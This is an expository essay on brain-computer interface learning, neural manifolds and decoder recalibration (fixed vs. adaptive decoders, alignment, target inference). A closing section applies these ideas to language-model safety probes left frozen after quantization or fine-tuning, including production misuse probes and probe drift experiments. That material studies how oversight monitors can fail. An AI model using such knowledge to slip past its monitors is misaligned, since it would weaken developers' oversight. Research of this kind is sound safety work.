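The data favoured reassociation on every measure. For each pattern recorded after learning, the researchers measured the distance to the most similar patterns from before learning. These distances were about what they would be if the repertoire had not changed, whereas realignment and rescaling both predicted a substantial shift. The factors that had gained influence over the cursor varied as much as before. The monkeys also remained slower with the new decoder than with the original. Reassociation predicts this because the old repertoire lacks some of the patterns that would drive the new cursor fastest.

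A milder form of realignment is harder to rule out. Shifting the patterns for each movement only about 15% of the way towards their ideal positions would have produced the improvement the monkeys showed, and such a small shift might not be visible in the repertoire as a whole. So the researchers looked at each movement separately. The patterns for a given direction had moved much further than 15%, because the monkeys were now using patterns they had previously used for other directions. This reuse also counts against the idea that the monkeys had merely dropped the patterns that no longer worked.

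Still, in sessions where a monkey learned more, its activity varied slightly more along the directions that moved the cursor under the new decoder, a small sign of realignment. The group concluded that realignment might play a minor part within an hour or two and a larger one over days or weeks.

After reassociation, the same neural pattern goes with a different intention. In the four-neuron example, the monkey at first produces (1, 1, 0, 0) when it wants to go right. After it learns the decoder with swapped factors, it produces (0, 0, 1, 1) instead. An observer still using the original decoder would read "up" every time the monkey wanted to go right.

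The old decoder still registers the pattern but assigns it the wrong goal, so this is not re-encoding. A check for unusual activity would miss the change, because every pattern belongs to the old repertoire. If something similar happened in a language model, a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error would not reveal it either. Once someone notices the problem, a few trials with known targets would be enough to relabel the patterns.

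How wrong the old decoder's output is depends on what it was meant to measure. Dadarlat and colleagues describe fast learning of this kind as re-aiming, in which the subject picks a different target for a movement it already knows. For example, a monkey might move the cursor right by intending to move its arm up. The old decoder would then still correctly identify the intended arm movement, but it would give the wrong direction for the cursor.

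### New patterns after days of practice

In 2019, Oby and colleagues, from the same group, returned to decoders outside the manifold and gave monkeys more time. In a summary that Bownds (2019) reproduces in *Re-skilling the brain*, they report that over several days the animals began to show new patterns of activity that let them control the cursor. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Pitt and CMU Researchers Discover How the Brain Changes*, the work established a causal link between the new patterns and the new behaviour. Such a link is much easier to establish with an interface than with ordinary movement, because the experimenters choose the decoder and can calculate exactly what each pattern does to the cursor.

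New patterns create a worse problem for an old readout than reassociation does. Suppose the monkey in the four-neuron example learns to split its pairs, and produces (1, 0, 1, 0) to go right and (0, 1, 0, 1) to go up. The new decoder separates these patterns perfectly, but the original decoder gives x = 0.5 and y = 0.5 for both. In this case of full re-encoding, no relabelling can help, because the difference between the patterns lies entirely in the original decoder's null space and the two intentions produce identical readings.

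Recalibration can also do less if engineers refit only part of the readout. Many decoders, including Sadtler and colleagues', first compress the activity into a few factors. In the example, both new patterns have the same factors, p = 0.5 and q = 0.5, so refitting the later stage without refitting the compression would not help. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* (2026) similarly found in simulations that freezing the estimate of the manifold hurt recovery from changes outside it, even when the decoder could still adapt. The paper proposes testing this in a real interface by letting the decoder adapt while holding the subspace it uses fixed.

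### People steering with brain scans

Until recently, the evidence on manifolds and learning came mainly from monkeys with implanted electrodes. In 2026, *Human learning of noninvasive brain–computer interfaces via manifold geometry*, by Erica Busch and colleagues at Yale and the University of Montreal, reported a comparable test in people. Dalton (2026) describes the design in *Scientists Let People Play Video Games Using Only Their Thoughts*. Healthy young adults had four sessions in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood flow rather than the firing of single neurons. In the first session, they used a joystick to guide an avatar through a virtual arena while the researchers recorded activity in brain regions involved in navigation and spatial movement. The T-PHATE algorithm then estimated the manifold of each participant's brain activity.

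In the other three sessions, the participants tried to move the avatar by thought alone. Every two seconds, the computer converted a new brain scan into a movement. Each session used a different mapping from brain activity to movement. The first followed the participant's strongest natural patterns, the second followed weaker natural ones, and the third required patterns that the participant's brain did not naturally produce. Participants learned to control the avatar in less than an hour with the two mappings that followed the manifold of natural patterns, but could not learn the third in that time.

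Brain activity also reorganized to suit the interface as people learned, and in some conditions how much it reorganized predicted how well they performed. The changes extended beyond the regions that controlled the avatar.

The agreement with the monkey results is striking because an electrode picks up spikes from one or a few neurons, whereas a scan averages over very many. Like the 2014 experiment, the Yale study gave each participant only one session with each mapping, so the results provide little evidence about what a week of practice would do. Earlier interfaces based on functional MRI sometimes took as many as ten sessions, and about a third of their users never learned to control them.

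### Why some decoders are easier to learn

A monkey doesn't know the decoder's weights, so it must use the cursor's movement to work out how to change its neural activity. Motor cortex has trillions of connections between neurons, and finding the right adjustment to each by trial and error would take far longer than an hour.

Re-aiming makes the problem much smaller. Theorists have explored this with a simulated motor cortex, in which a few command variables θ drive a large network. The variables might stand for the direction and speed of an intended reach. Learning changes only these commands and leaves the connections alone. The model looks for the commands that make

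‖y(θ) − y*‖² + cost(θ)

as small as possible, where y(θ) is the decoder's output, y* is the output that the task requires, and the cost stands for the energy that the inputs to the network use. With just two variables to adjust, the simulated network found good solutions for decoders inside the manifold but not for those outside it. The model therefore reproduces the main result of the 2014 experiment without any rewiring in motor cortex. It does assume that the brain finds the best commands, and leaves open how the brain would do so.

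Even among the decoders that Sadtler and colleagues tested inside the manifold, some were much easier to learn than others. Gurnani, Liu and Brunton (2026) argue in *Feedback control of recurrent circuits imposes dynamical constraints on learning* that how easy a decoder is to learn depends on the order of the activity patterns it needs, as well as on the patterns themselves. If a network's activity tends to pass through patterns A, B and C in that order, a decoder that needs C, then B, then A may be hard to learn, even though the network produces all three.

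Gurnani and colleagues trained simulated networks to steer a cursor using feedback about its position. They tested 170 new decoders inside the manifold and 135 outside it, and let only the networks' input connections change. After 200 trials, the median improvement in success rate, on a normalized scale, was 0.9 for the inside decoders and 0.4 for the outside ones. Results varied widely within each group. Much of this variation depended on controllability, which is how easily inputs can steer the network's activity in the directions the decoder uses.

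When Gurnani and colleagues instead let the connections within the network change, the correlations between its neurons reorganized, which doesn't match what happens in monkeys during fast learning. The 2018 analysis also suggested that the inputs were more likely to have changed, because rewiring motor cortex during an hour of practice should have changed its repertoire of activity patterns too. Both arguments are indirect, since neither group observed connections changing in an animal.

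How far neural activity can change also depends on which part of the brain drives the interface. Dadarlat and colleagues report that monkeys can learn a wide range of decoders with primary motor and premotor cortex. With posterior parietal cortex, which helps to plan the goals of movements, people and animals struggle to learn decoders that they can't control by re-aiming. One possible reason is that this region mainly represents goals, so a subject can change the goal but little else. The difference may also come from feedback, because users of parietal interfaces usually make a discrete choice, whereas users of motor cortex interfaces can steer continuously and see the effect of each correction. Existing comparisons don't separate these explanations.

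With more time, neural activity can change in more specific ways. When experimenters alter the decoder's weights for only some neurons, the brain at first responds mostly with a change across the whole population, as if the monkey had changed its aim. Over days, changes specific to the altered neurons appear. This suggests that the brain gradually works out which neurons are responsible for the errors, and Dadarlat and colleagues note that this process may require sleep. Learning can also depend on regions that the decoder does not read. Blocking plasticity in the striatum, a deep brain structure that contributes to learning, can prevent an animal from learning a decoder that reads only motor cortex.

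A stronger incentive doesn't seem to shorten the time monkeys need to produce new patterns of neural activity. In the 2018 analysis, monkeys that had more to gain from new patterns did not produce more of them within the session.

### Are the limits fixed or only slow to change?

The monkeys in the 2019 experiment produced new activity patterns after several days, but some accounts treat the manifold as close to permanent. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* (2021) describes evidence that one stable manifold underlies several skilled wrist and grasping movements and persists over long periods of the same task, so that learning takes place within a fixed structure. The University of Pittsburgh's *A Pittsburgh discovery about learning comes full circle* (2026) goes further and describes activity outside the manifold as difficult to learn "even with extensive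 practice", although the monkeys in the 2014 experiment did not have extensive practice with any one decoder. In the same article, Aaron Batista, who helped lead both experiments, is more moderate, calling groups of neurons "quite rigid" but describing building new ones as "a slow, gradual process".

Monkey P's success with the shuffled decoder is also evidence against a permanent limit, because Sadtler and colleagues made their outside-manifold decoders in much the same way. However, Ganguly and Carmena did not measure a manifold, so nobody knows how far outside it the shuffled decoder lay.

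It is less clear whether patterns that look new really are. Researchers estimate the manifold from a short calibration task, and a simple task may elicit only some of the patterns the neurons can produce. In the re-aiming simulation, for example, calibration used two command variables and left the rest at zero. Once the other variables were used, the network could produce patterns outside the measured manifold without any change in its connections. A monkey that takes days to master an outside-manifold decoder might be forming new patterns, or it might be discovering that a pattern it uses for something else, such as twisting its wrist, also works with the decoder.

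The measured manifold predicted which decoders the monkeys could learn within a session, so it can't be only a by-product of the task. But that result fits either explanation of the slower learning. To distinguish them, researchers would need to record the same neurons during many different behaviours before training began, and check whether the patterns that appeared later were already present in those recordings.

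The human evidence doesn't settle the question either. In *De Novo Brain-Computer Interfacing Deforms Manifold of Populational Neural Activity Patterns*, Iwama, Zhang and Ushiba (2022) recorded brain waves from the scalp while people learned to use an interface, and found that the manifold changed shape. Scalp electrodes pool the activity of large areas, so this change could come from new patterns among neurons or from old patterns in new proportions. Repeating the Yale experiment with a week of sessions on the outside mapping would test more directly whether people, like monkeys, can get past the limit with practice.

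The evidence suggests that the limits on motor cortex activity can change, but slowly. An old decoder might therefore match familiar patterns to the wrong goals after an hour of learning, and be unable to detect some goals after a week. Nobody has shown that every decoder becomes learnable with enough practice, and Gurnani and colleagues' simulations suggest that some directions of neural activity may stay hard to reach as long as the connections within the network stay the same.

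## How brain decoders are recalibrated and what that does to learning

Monkey P practised with one unchanged decoder for 19 days, which few people with a brain implant do. Interfaces that record from inside the cortex often need recalibration every day, and the user usually can't use the device for anything else during recalibration. Recalibration restores control, but it also changes the decoder that the brain has been adapting to. Whether the user's skill survives depends largely on how much of the old decoder the method keeps and how it estimates what the user was trying to do.

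### Unstable recordings and learning users

A decoder can go out of date because the recordings change or because the user does. Electrodes shift in the tissue, devices degrade, and neurons move in and out of range, even if the brain controls movement as before. Users also learn, with practice, to produce activity that suits the decoder. Recalibration can correct for a shifted electrode, but it can also undo some of what the user has learned.

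Ma, Rizzoglio and colleagues (2023), in *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time*, recorded brain activity in six monkeys doing practised hand, wrist and arm tasks over periods of about 30 to 100 days. The monkeys' movements were generally stable, but a decoder fitted on one day predicted them poorly on others, sometimes after only a few days. The decoders ran on stored recordings and didn't control anything, so the monkeys had no reason to adapt to them. Instability in the recordings probably caused the poor predictions.

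In *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, Wilson, Stein and colleagues measured how quickly decoders go out of date in T5, a man with a spinal cord injury and two 96-channel electrode arrays in his motor cortex. They analyzed 73 cursor sessions over five years and separated two kinds of change, which correspond to the shift and the rotation in the earlier two-dimensional example.

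In a baseline shift, a channel's average firing rate changes but its preference for certain directions doesn't. This adds a constant error to the decoder's output, which pushes the cursor in one direction. Wilson and colleagues divided this error by the strength of the output when T5 was pushing hardest. The ratio averaged 0.24 later in the same session, and its median after one to two weeks was about 0.79, enough to make control almost impossible. The simple remedy is to measure each channel's new average and subtract it.

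A tuning change is a change in the channels' preferred directions or in the strength of those preferences, and new averages don't correct for it. Wilson and colleagues measured this by comparing the weights of decoders fitted to different sessions. The median angle between decoders fitted one to two weeks apart was about 71 degrees. Two decoders fitted to different parts of the same session also differed by about 41 degrees, so some of the difference between sessions may be estimation error.

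T5's recordings may have been unusually unstable. Wilson and colleagues cite an analysis of monkey recordings in which fixed linear decoders performed consistently for hundreds of days. It's also hard to say how much of T5's tuning change came from the hardware, because he used the interface throughout and his behaviour could have changed.

*Changes in cortical network connectivity with long-term brain-machine interface exposure* points out that recalibration makes it harder to separate the effects of the user's learning from those of changes to the decoder. If accuracy rises while engineers keep refitting the decoder, the increase doesn't show how much the user learned, if anything.

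### Refitting with known targets

Researchers usually calibrate a decoder by telling the user what to intend. In *Advantages of closed-loop calibration in intracortical brain-computer interfaces for people with tetraplegia*, Jarosiewicz, Masse and colleagues describe the typical procedure, in which the user imagines controlling a cursor that the computer moves automatically. Because the target is known, the computer can pair each moment of neural activity with a direction.

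Wilson and colleagues used a similar method for T5, with recordings in which he was steering the cursor himself. If g is the target's position and p is the cursor's, the correct answer at time t is the arrow from one to the other:

y_t = g_t − p_t

The computer then looks for the weights W that make

Σ‖y_t − Wx_t‖² + λ‖W‖²

as small as possible, where x_t is the list of firing rates. The second term keeps the weights from growing too large.

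This method assumes that the user wants to move the cursor straight to the target at every moment, which is reasonable when the screen shows one target and the user is cooperating. It can correct for both baseline shifts and tuning changes, but the user has to stop and do the calibration task. The new weights also don't depend on the old ones, so a neuron that pushed the cursor left yesterday may push it up today.

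### Small updates during use

In closed-loop decoder adaptation, the algorithm updates the decoder while the user is controlling the cursor. Many of these systems use a Kalman filter, which combines two linear models. *Distinct neural representations during a brain-machine interface and manual reaching task* gives the standard form, which in slightly different notation is

c_(t+1) = Ac_t + noise

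n_t = Cc_t + noise

The first equation predicts the cursor's next state c, such as its position and velocity, from its current one. The second relates that state to the neural activity n. The filter uses both to estimate where the cursor should go. In the same experiment, the researchers adapted one monkey's decoder with an algorithm called SmoothBatch, which relies on knowing the target of each reach, and then held the decoder fixed.

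A gradual update blends the old parameters with a new estimate from the last batch of data:

W_new = (1 − γ)W_old + γW_batch

The learning rate γ ranges from 0, which keeps the decoder fixed, to 1, which makes every update a full refit. If the old and new weights are equally strong but 41 degrees apart, like two fits from a single session with T5, a full refit turns the decoder by 41 degrees, while an update with γ = 0.1 turns it by about 4 degrees.

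Orsborn and colleagues (2014) used this kind of decoder adaptation to improve monkeys' initial control and to compensate for changes in the recordings. The monkeys still developed a skill, which they retained and which became resistant to interference from the brain networks that control natural movement. The brain can therefore learn to use a decoder that doesn't stay completely fixed.

Updating the decoder affects what the brain learns. According to Dadarlat and colleagues, the relationship between neural activity and movement becomes stable with either a fixed or a periodically updated decoder, but it changes less along the way with periodic updates. Some of the largest changes are in which neural signals contribute to control. In Albert You's dissertation, *Neural Correlates of Learning of Brain-Machine Interfaces*, monkeys' neural activity became more exploratory after the decoder's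 weights changed, then settled over many days. Decoders that gave better control at the start did not speed up this neural adaptation.

The main limitation is that the algorithm still depends on knowing the user's goal. *Guiding functional reorganization of motor redundancy using a body-machine interface* warns that decoder adaptation may not be feasible when nobody can reasonably estimate that goal. This is often the case when someone is browsing the web, but much less so in a laboratory task.

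### Carrying the weights over to the next day

A team at the University of California, San Francisco tested what happens when each day's adaptation starts from the previous day's weights (Freeman, 2020, *Stable recordings enable ‘plug-and-play’ control of brain–computer interface*). The only participant, a man with paralysis in all four limbs, had 128 electrodes on the surface of his brain and moved a cursor by imagining movements of his neck and right wrist.

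At first, the researchers reset the decoder every day and let it adapt from scratch. The man could take hours to master the cursor, and on some days he never did. When they stopped resetting the decoder, his performance improved over many days. The study's abstract, which Inverse reprints, describes this result as the consolidation of a neural map and says that daily resets made performance worse and relearning variable.

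After several weeks of this, the researchers reset the decoder again. The man quickly produced the same patterns of activity as before, and the algorithm converged on its former solution. So he had retained the skill, and his consistent activity served as training data for the decoder. Later, he used the interface for 44 days with no retraining and no decline in performance.

The daily resets came first, so some of the later improvement could be due to extra practice. The experiment also had only one participant. Electrodes on the brain's surface, like the ones used here, tend to give steadier signals than those inside it, because each one sums the activity of thousands of neurons. A decoder that lasts 44 days with these recordings might not last nearly as long with recordings from inside the brain, such as T5's.

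### Aligning new activity with old activity

Another approach, realignment, leaves the decoder unchanged and transforms new recordings to resemble those from the day it was fitted. Realignment needs no labels, so the user doesn't have to do a calibration task. Developers can do something similar for a probe after a language model update.

Factor alignment starts with the factor analysis that Sadtler and colleagues used to find the intrinsic manifold. The computer fits one model to the reference day, with a matrix Λ₁ that describes how each channel responds to the shared factors, and another to the new day, with a matrix Λ₂. The two sets of factors can have different orientations even if the brain hasn't changed, so the computer looks for the rotation Q that makes

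‖Λ₁ − Λ₂Q‖²

as small as possible, using channels that seem to have stayed the same. It then rotates the new factors into the old coordinates and passes them to the old decoder.

*Stabilization of a brain-computer interface via the alignment of low-dimensional spaces* tested this alignment method in monkeys controlling a cursor. The monkeys regained proficient control after severe and abrupt disruptions to the recordings. But the method needs enough stable channels to estimate the rotation that aligns the spaces.

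Adversarial networks can correct more complicated changes. A generator network transforms the new recordings, and a discriminator network is trained to distinguish the transformed recordings from the old ones. Training improves both networks until the transformed recordings closely resemble the old ones. A version called Cycle-GAN also learns the reverse transformation and penalizes any difference between a recording and the result of transforming it and then reversing the transformation.

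Ma and colleagues compared Cycle-GAN, an earlier adversarial method called ADAN, and factor alignment on their monkey recordings. For each method, they measured how much less variance the old decoder explained than a decoder fitted on the same day. One day after the reference day, the same-day decoders explained a little over 0.7 of the variance, and the average loss was 0.02 for Cycle-GAN, 0.06 for ADAN and 0.11 for factor alignment. The losses grew over time with all three methods.

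Alignment can fail even when the distributions match. Suppose the activity for right, up, left and down is (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). If tuning rotates by 90 degrees, right becomes (0, 1), up becomes (−1, 0), and so on. The four points are still the same, so a method that compares only their distribution detects no change. But the old decoder now sends the cursor up when the user wants to go right. Real activity is rarely this symmetrical, but Wilson and colleagues suspect that something similar explains some of factor alignment's failures with T5.

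Reassociation, in which a monkey uses its old activity patterns for different movements, causes the same problem. A matched distribution shows that the decoder is receiving familiar activity, but not that the activity still corresponds to the same intended movements.

### Inferring what the user wanted

Retrospective target inference (RTI) recalibrates a decoder using the cursor's movements instead of comparing neural activity. If the user moves the cursor to a button and clicks, the button was probably the target, so the computer can label the preceding seconds of neural activity with the direction of the button and refit the decoder.

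Wilson and colleagues extended it with a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that infers a sequence of unseen states from noisy observations. In their method, PRI-T, the unseen state is the user's target, which could be any point on a 20-by-20 grid. The observations are the cursor's position and the velocity commands from the old decoder. The model finds the most likely sequence of targets and calculates the probability that each one is correct at each moment. The computer then refits the decoder using these targets as labels, and can give more weight to those with a higher probability.

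PRI-T doesn't need a click, so it can use periods when someone moves the cursor without selecting anything. It also assumes nothing about individual neurons, only that people generally move the cursor towards what they want and that the old decoder is still good enough to show where they are heading.

Language can provide similar information when the output is text. *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Fan et al., 2023) used a language model to correct the output of a handwriting interface, then updated the decoder using the corrected text as labels. One participant maintained an accuracy of 93.84% over 403 days.

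### How an unlabelled update can reinforce its own mistakes

Inferred labels are risky because the old decoder helps produce them. Suppose a decoder distinguishes "left" from "right" using one number. Left gives −1, right gives 1, and the threshold is halfway between, at 0. Each day the computer labels the new readings using the current threshold, averages the readings under each label, and moves the threshold to the midpoint of the two averages.

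If both readings drift upwards by 0.5, left gives −0.5 and right gives 1.5. The old threshold still labels both correctly, and the update moves it to 0.5, halfway between them. The decoder fully recovers without anyone supplying the correct labels.

Now suppose the readings drift by 1.5 before the first update:

1. Left gives 0.5 and right gives 2.5, so the old threshold labels both as "right".
2. The average for "right" becomes 1.5. There are no new examples of "left", so its average stays at −1.
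3. The threshold moves to the midpoint, 0.25.
4. Left still gives 0.5, which is above the new threshold, so the next update uses the same wrong labels.

More data of the same kind won't help, because every new "left" reading is labeled "right". Three daily updates would have followed the same drift in steps of 0.5, with no wrong labels.

With a cursor, the user can break this loop. A user who wants to go left but sees the cursor moving right will try to correct it. If the cursor eventually reaches the left-hand target, its path is evidence that the decoder's first outputs were wrong. This only works if the user has enough control to reach the target. In simulations with very weak neural signals, RTI performed badly because there were too few successful selections to learn from.

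To avoid one large jump, engineers can align each day with the day before and combine the rotations, but the errors accumulate. If each rotation is off by a random 5 degrees, the typical error after 60 days is about √60 × 5, or 39 degrees. Because each alignment uses the previous day's as its reference, even a perfect one passes on all the earlier errors.

### Two months in simulation and one month with T5

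Wilson and colleagues compared these methods on T5's old recordings, in a simulation and with T5 himself. For the old recordings, they fitted a decoder to one session, recalibrated it without labels for a later one and compared the result with a full supervised refit. Among pairs of sessions in which correcting the averages already worked fairly well, factor alignment, ADAN and PRI-T all reached about 90% of the supervised score. All three did badly when the tuning had rotated far. Target inference therefore showed no advantage over alignment in the five years of recordings when each method recalibrated in a single step.

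The simulation tested repeated updates. A simulated user steered a cursor for 60 days while the neural tuning drifted at a rate matched to T5's. Each day's tuning kept about 91% of its overlap with the day before, so by day 60 almost none of the original tuning remained. These are the average times needed to reach a target on that day:

| Method | One update, directly from day 0 | Updates chained from day to day |
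|---|---|---|
| Old weights, with only the cursor's speed adjusted | 9.57 seconds | Not applicable |
| Factor alignment | 8.58 seconds | About twice the supervised time |
| RTI | 8.37 seconds | 1.78 seconds |
| PRI-T | 7.91 seconds | 1.50 seconds |
| Supervised refit with known targets | 1.54 seconds | Not applicable |

Chaining helped every method, but only target inference kept up with supervised refitting. Some simulated runs with chained factor alignment became completely uncontrollable.

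To find out why, Wilson and colleagues let the chained alignments run until the decoder was at least 70 degrees off, then tried five more days of updates with each method. Extra data helped factor alignment avoid new errors but didn't remove the old ones. RTI and PRI-T reduced the error to far below its starting level, because the simulated user kept correcting the cursor, which provided new evidence about the targets.

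T5 then alternated between three decoders on six days over four weeks. One had fixed weights and corrected averages, one used factor alignment, and one used PRI-T. PRI-T performed best overall, especially when his neural activity was furthest from that of the first day. Factor alignment varied a lot and often did no better than the fixed weights. By day 28, the fixed decoder's average time had fallen to 3.61 seconds, from 6.83 on day 14, and T5's activity seemed to have moved back towards its original pattern instead of drifting further away.

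The trial with T5 supports target inference, but it didn't test long chains of alignments, so the evidence that alignment errors accumulate comes from the simulation. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that alternating between three decoders may also have disadvantaged factor alignment, because T5 had less chance to settle into stable activity with any one of them.

### When the user and the decoder both learn

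Even with perfect labels, a decoder that adapts too fast can interfere with a user who is also adapting. Suppose the cursor moves at 80% of the speed the user wants. The user pushes 25% harder, which would be exactly right if the decoder stayed the same. At the same time, the algorithm raises the decoder's gain by 25%, which would be exactly right if the user did nothing. The cursor now moves at

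0.8 × 1.25 × 1.25 = 1.25

times the desired speed. If both then reduce their contribution by a fifth, the speed falls back to 0.8, and the cycle starts again.

Let e be the logarithm of the actual speed divided by the desired speed, so that e = 0 means perfect control. If the user corrects a fraction η of this error in each round and the decoder corrects a fraction γ, then

e_next = (1 − η − γ)e.

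The error shrinks only if η + γ is between 0 and 2. In the example, both fractions are 1, so the error changes sign each round and never gets smaller. If both are tiny, control improves slowly. But if γ is 0.5, the error at least halves in each round for any η between 0 and 1, so engineers don't need to know exactly how fast the user learns.

*A mathematical model for the two-learners problem* (Müller, Vidaurre and colleagues, 2017) found much the same in a richer model, where a human and a machine adjust linear systems to reduce a shared error. With some settings, the two learners stalled or fell out of sync. Control improved quickly across a broad range of intermediate learning rates for the machine, mostly regardless of the human's rate. In an experiment where people controlled a distorted cursor, intermediate rates also gave the best performance and ratings.

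The equation also shows that decoder adaptation can reduce how much the user learns. If the process settles, the user makes a share η/(η + γ) of the total correction. A user with η = 0.1 makes the whole correction if the decoder is fixed, but only a tenth of it if γ = 0.9. The fast decoder gives good control sooner, but the user's activity hardly changes.

Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015), in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, showed that under their model's assumptions, co-adaptation can't outperform the best fixed decoder paired with a user who learns it perfectly. But engineers usually don't know the best decoder in advance, and the best decoder may change when the electrodes move.

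*UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (Gillam, 2026) describes how a University of Washington team used game theory to predict how users and adaptive decoders influence each other. Participants steered a cursor with muscle signals from the forearm while the decoder adapted to them. The decoder's learning rate affected both performance and the users' measured behaviour.

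However, a user's measured behaviour can change even when the user acts the same way. Waggoner (2026) notes in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* that the team estimated each user's control strategy by regressing muscle activity on the state of the task, and that the decoder influences which states occur. Imagine a user who always pushes towards the target with a force of 1, however far away it is. If the cursor is usually 1 centimetre from the target, regression gives a slope of 1. If a worse decoder leaves it 2 centimetres away, the slope is 0.5, though the user hasn't changed. Waggoner also proves that a user's strategy can change without changing the estimate. Adding small random changes to the decoder could help separate the user's response from these effects.

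### Fixed and recalibrated classifiers compared in people

Iwama and colleagues directly compared fixed and recalibrated classifiers, using brain waves recorded from the scalp. They randomly assigned 21 adults who had never used a brain-computer interface to one of three classifiers. Everyone completed 16 blocks of 20 trials within two hours. In each trial, they rested for five seconds and then imagined a movement for five seconds, and the classifier was used to tell the two states apart.

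One fixed classifier used a single electrode over the part of the motor cortex that controls the right hand to detect a weakening of the 8–13 hertz rhythm, which normally happens when people imagine moving that hand. The other fixed classifier detected the same weakening at the top of the head, where the obvious strategies, such as imagining foot movements, tend to strengthen the rhythm. Participants using this classifier had to find a way to move a virtual tail. The third classifier used electrodes across the whole head, and the computer rebuilt it after every block from that block's data.

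To measure changes in brain activity, the researchers calculated the strength of five frequency bands at each channel. This gave 645 numbers for each moment, which they compressed into a three-dimensional map. They then measured the distance between rest and imagined movement along the classifier's axis, and the angle between that axis and the line joining the two states. If people adapt to the classifier, the distance should grow and the angle should shrink.

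With the fixed hand classifier, the distance grew and the angle shrank between the first four blocks and the last four (p = 0.016 for both). All seven people changed in the same direction on both measures, which gives the lowest p-value this test can produce for a group that size. With the fixed tail classifier, the angle shrank (p = 0.016), but the increase in distance wasn't significant (p = 0.078). With the recalibrated classifier, neither measure changed detectably (p = 0.47 and 0.82). Yet scores rose in all three groups, so people using the recalibrated classifier seem to have done better mainly because the classifier improved.

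This fits the idea that a fast-adapting decoder leaves the user little to learn, but the evidence is limited. A modest change could be missed in a group of seven, and the recalibrated classifier also differed from the others by using signals from the whole head. Its axis moved after every block, which makes a steady change in brain activity harder to detect. In all three groups, the axis in the compressed map captured only about a fifth of the variance in the signal the classifier used.

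The recalibration in this experiment was also abrupt. Iwama and colleagues suggest that rebuilding the classifier each time may have interfered with people's attempts to adapt, and they note that earlier studies with trial-by-trial updates found that both the user and the classifier adapted. *Co-adaptive Training Improves Efficacy of a Multi-Day EEG-Based Motor Imagery BCI Training* reports a benefit from letting the two learn together over several days. So the EEG comparison is better evidence against frequent full rebuilds than against adapting the classifier in general.

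### Why gradual updates preserve skill

Dadarlat and colleagues conclude that fully retraining decoders every day disrupts learning, while occasional adaptation produces signs of skill similar to those seen with a fixed decoder. Daily refits also kept Ganguly and Carmena's monkeys from forming a stable map. Small updates are likely less disruptive because the activity that worked yesterday still mostly works, so the user can correct the slight error without abandoning the strategy.

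A full refit can change the weights a lot even when nothing has gone wrong, because decoders with different weights can fit the calibration data about equally well. Someone who has spent days learning how each pattern of activity moves the cursor then has to relearn some of it. If the decoder changes every morning, the brain may never have enough time to learn which neurons cause the errors.

Gradual updates can still go wrong. If every small update has the same bias, the decoder will eventually be as far off as after one bad refit. After a sudden disruption, such as an array moving by a fraction of a millimetre, gradual updates can leave the user with poor control for longer than a full refit would. The San Francisco experiment suggests that for a skilled user with stable recordings, it may be best not to update the decoder at all.

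### Recalibrating speech interfaces

Speech interfaces have the same problem, but with a more difficult kind of label. In their September 2026 review, Khajehnejad and colleagues recommend judging speech interfaces by their stability across sessions and calibration burden, as well as their accuracy on recorded data.

Timing is part of the difficulty. Someone who can't speak aloud gives no clear sign of when each attempted sound or word begins, whereas a cursor has a position at every moment. The computer must match each stretch of neural activity to a sound before it can use them for retraining. Delayed or inconsistent feedback can also alter the neural activity, because the brain compares what it hears with what it expected to hear.

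How an interface goes out of date depends partly on what it decodes. Khajehnejad and colleagues warn that decoders for low-level features, such as movements of the mouth and tongue, may be vulnerable to noise and drift. Decoders for words or meanings can draw more on a language model, but the language model may then outweigh the neural evidence.

Recalibration can reinforce errors, especially when the training label is text that a language model has corrected. If a user tries to say an unusual surname and the language model replaces it with a common word, the update trains the decoder to associate that neural activity with the common word. The next attempt is then more likely to fail in the same way, and the output will still look fluent. Asking the user to confirm sentences before the computer trains on them would catch many of these errors, but would take some effort.

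### What each strategy can repair

| Strategy | What has to stay constant | What it repairs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting the averages | Each channel's tuning | Baseline shifts | Tuning changes remain |
| Daily refit with known targets | The user's cooperation with the calibration task | Baseline shifts and tuning changes, as long as the signal is still there | It interrupts use, and abrupt changes in the weights can disrupt learned skill |
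| Closed-loop adaptation | A known goal, and a user who heads towards it | Poor initial control and gradual drift | It can oscillate with a fast-learning user, leave the user little to learn, or follow wrong goals |
| Carrying weights over | Most of the relationship between signals and intentions from one day to the next | The loss of skill caused by daily resets | A sudden change in the recordings makes the old weights a poor starting point |
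| Aligning activity with an earlier day | The shape of the activity's distribution and what each part of it means; factor alignment also needs some stable channels | Changes in which channels carry the signal, and moderate rotations | It can match patterns to the wrong intentions, and chained errors build up |
| Inferring targets or text | The way people move towards targets, or the regularities of their language | Baseline shifts and tuning changes, if updates are frequent enough | Wrong labels reinforce themselves once control is too poor for the user to correct them |

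## Safety probes left unchanged while the model is updated

A person steering a cursor with a brain implant can see its errors and correct them, but a language model normally gets no feedback from the probes that read it. When developers update the model to make it cheaper or better at some task, the update doesn't adjust its activations to suit the old probe or to evade it, so any resulting probe errors are due to drift.

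Google has deployed probes that detect misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. Their design was informed by *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which tested ways of detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe adds little to the cost of running the model because it uses activations the model has already computed, whereas having a second language model read every prompt could double that cost. The paper found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones even when the model stayed the same. Most of the experiments below keep the prompts the same and change the model.

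### Compression and fine-tuning

Duan fitted four kinds of linear probe on two open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then froze the probes. One kind detected harmful requests, another detected personal information, and a third detected high-stakes situations. The fourth, called refusal-compliance, separated unsafe prompts from safe ones that only sound unsafe.

Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it runs more cheaply. The other seven used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves a large weight matrix W alone and learns a small correction to it:

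W′ = W + BA

B and A are thin matrices, so their product can change W in only a few dimensions (16 in these experiments). Duan trained one correction on general instructions, one on safety and refusals, and one on removing personal information from text. Each counted as two updates, because Duan tested it both as a separate add-on and merged into W. For the last update, QLoRA, Duan trained a safety correction on top of a quantized model.

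Each probe had versions for six layers and five random samples of the training data. This gave 2,520 cells, each one frozen probe tested on one updated model.

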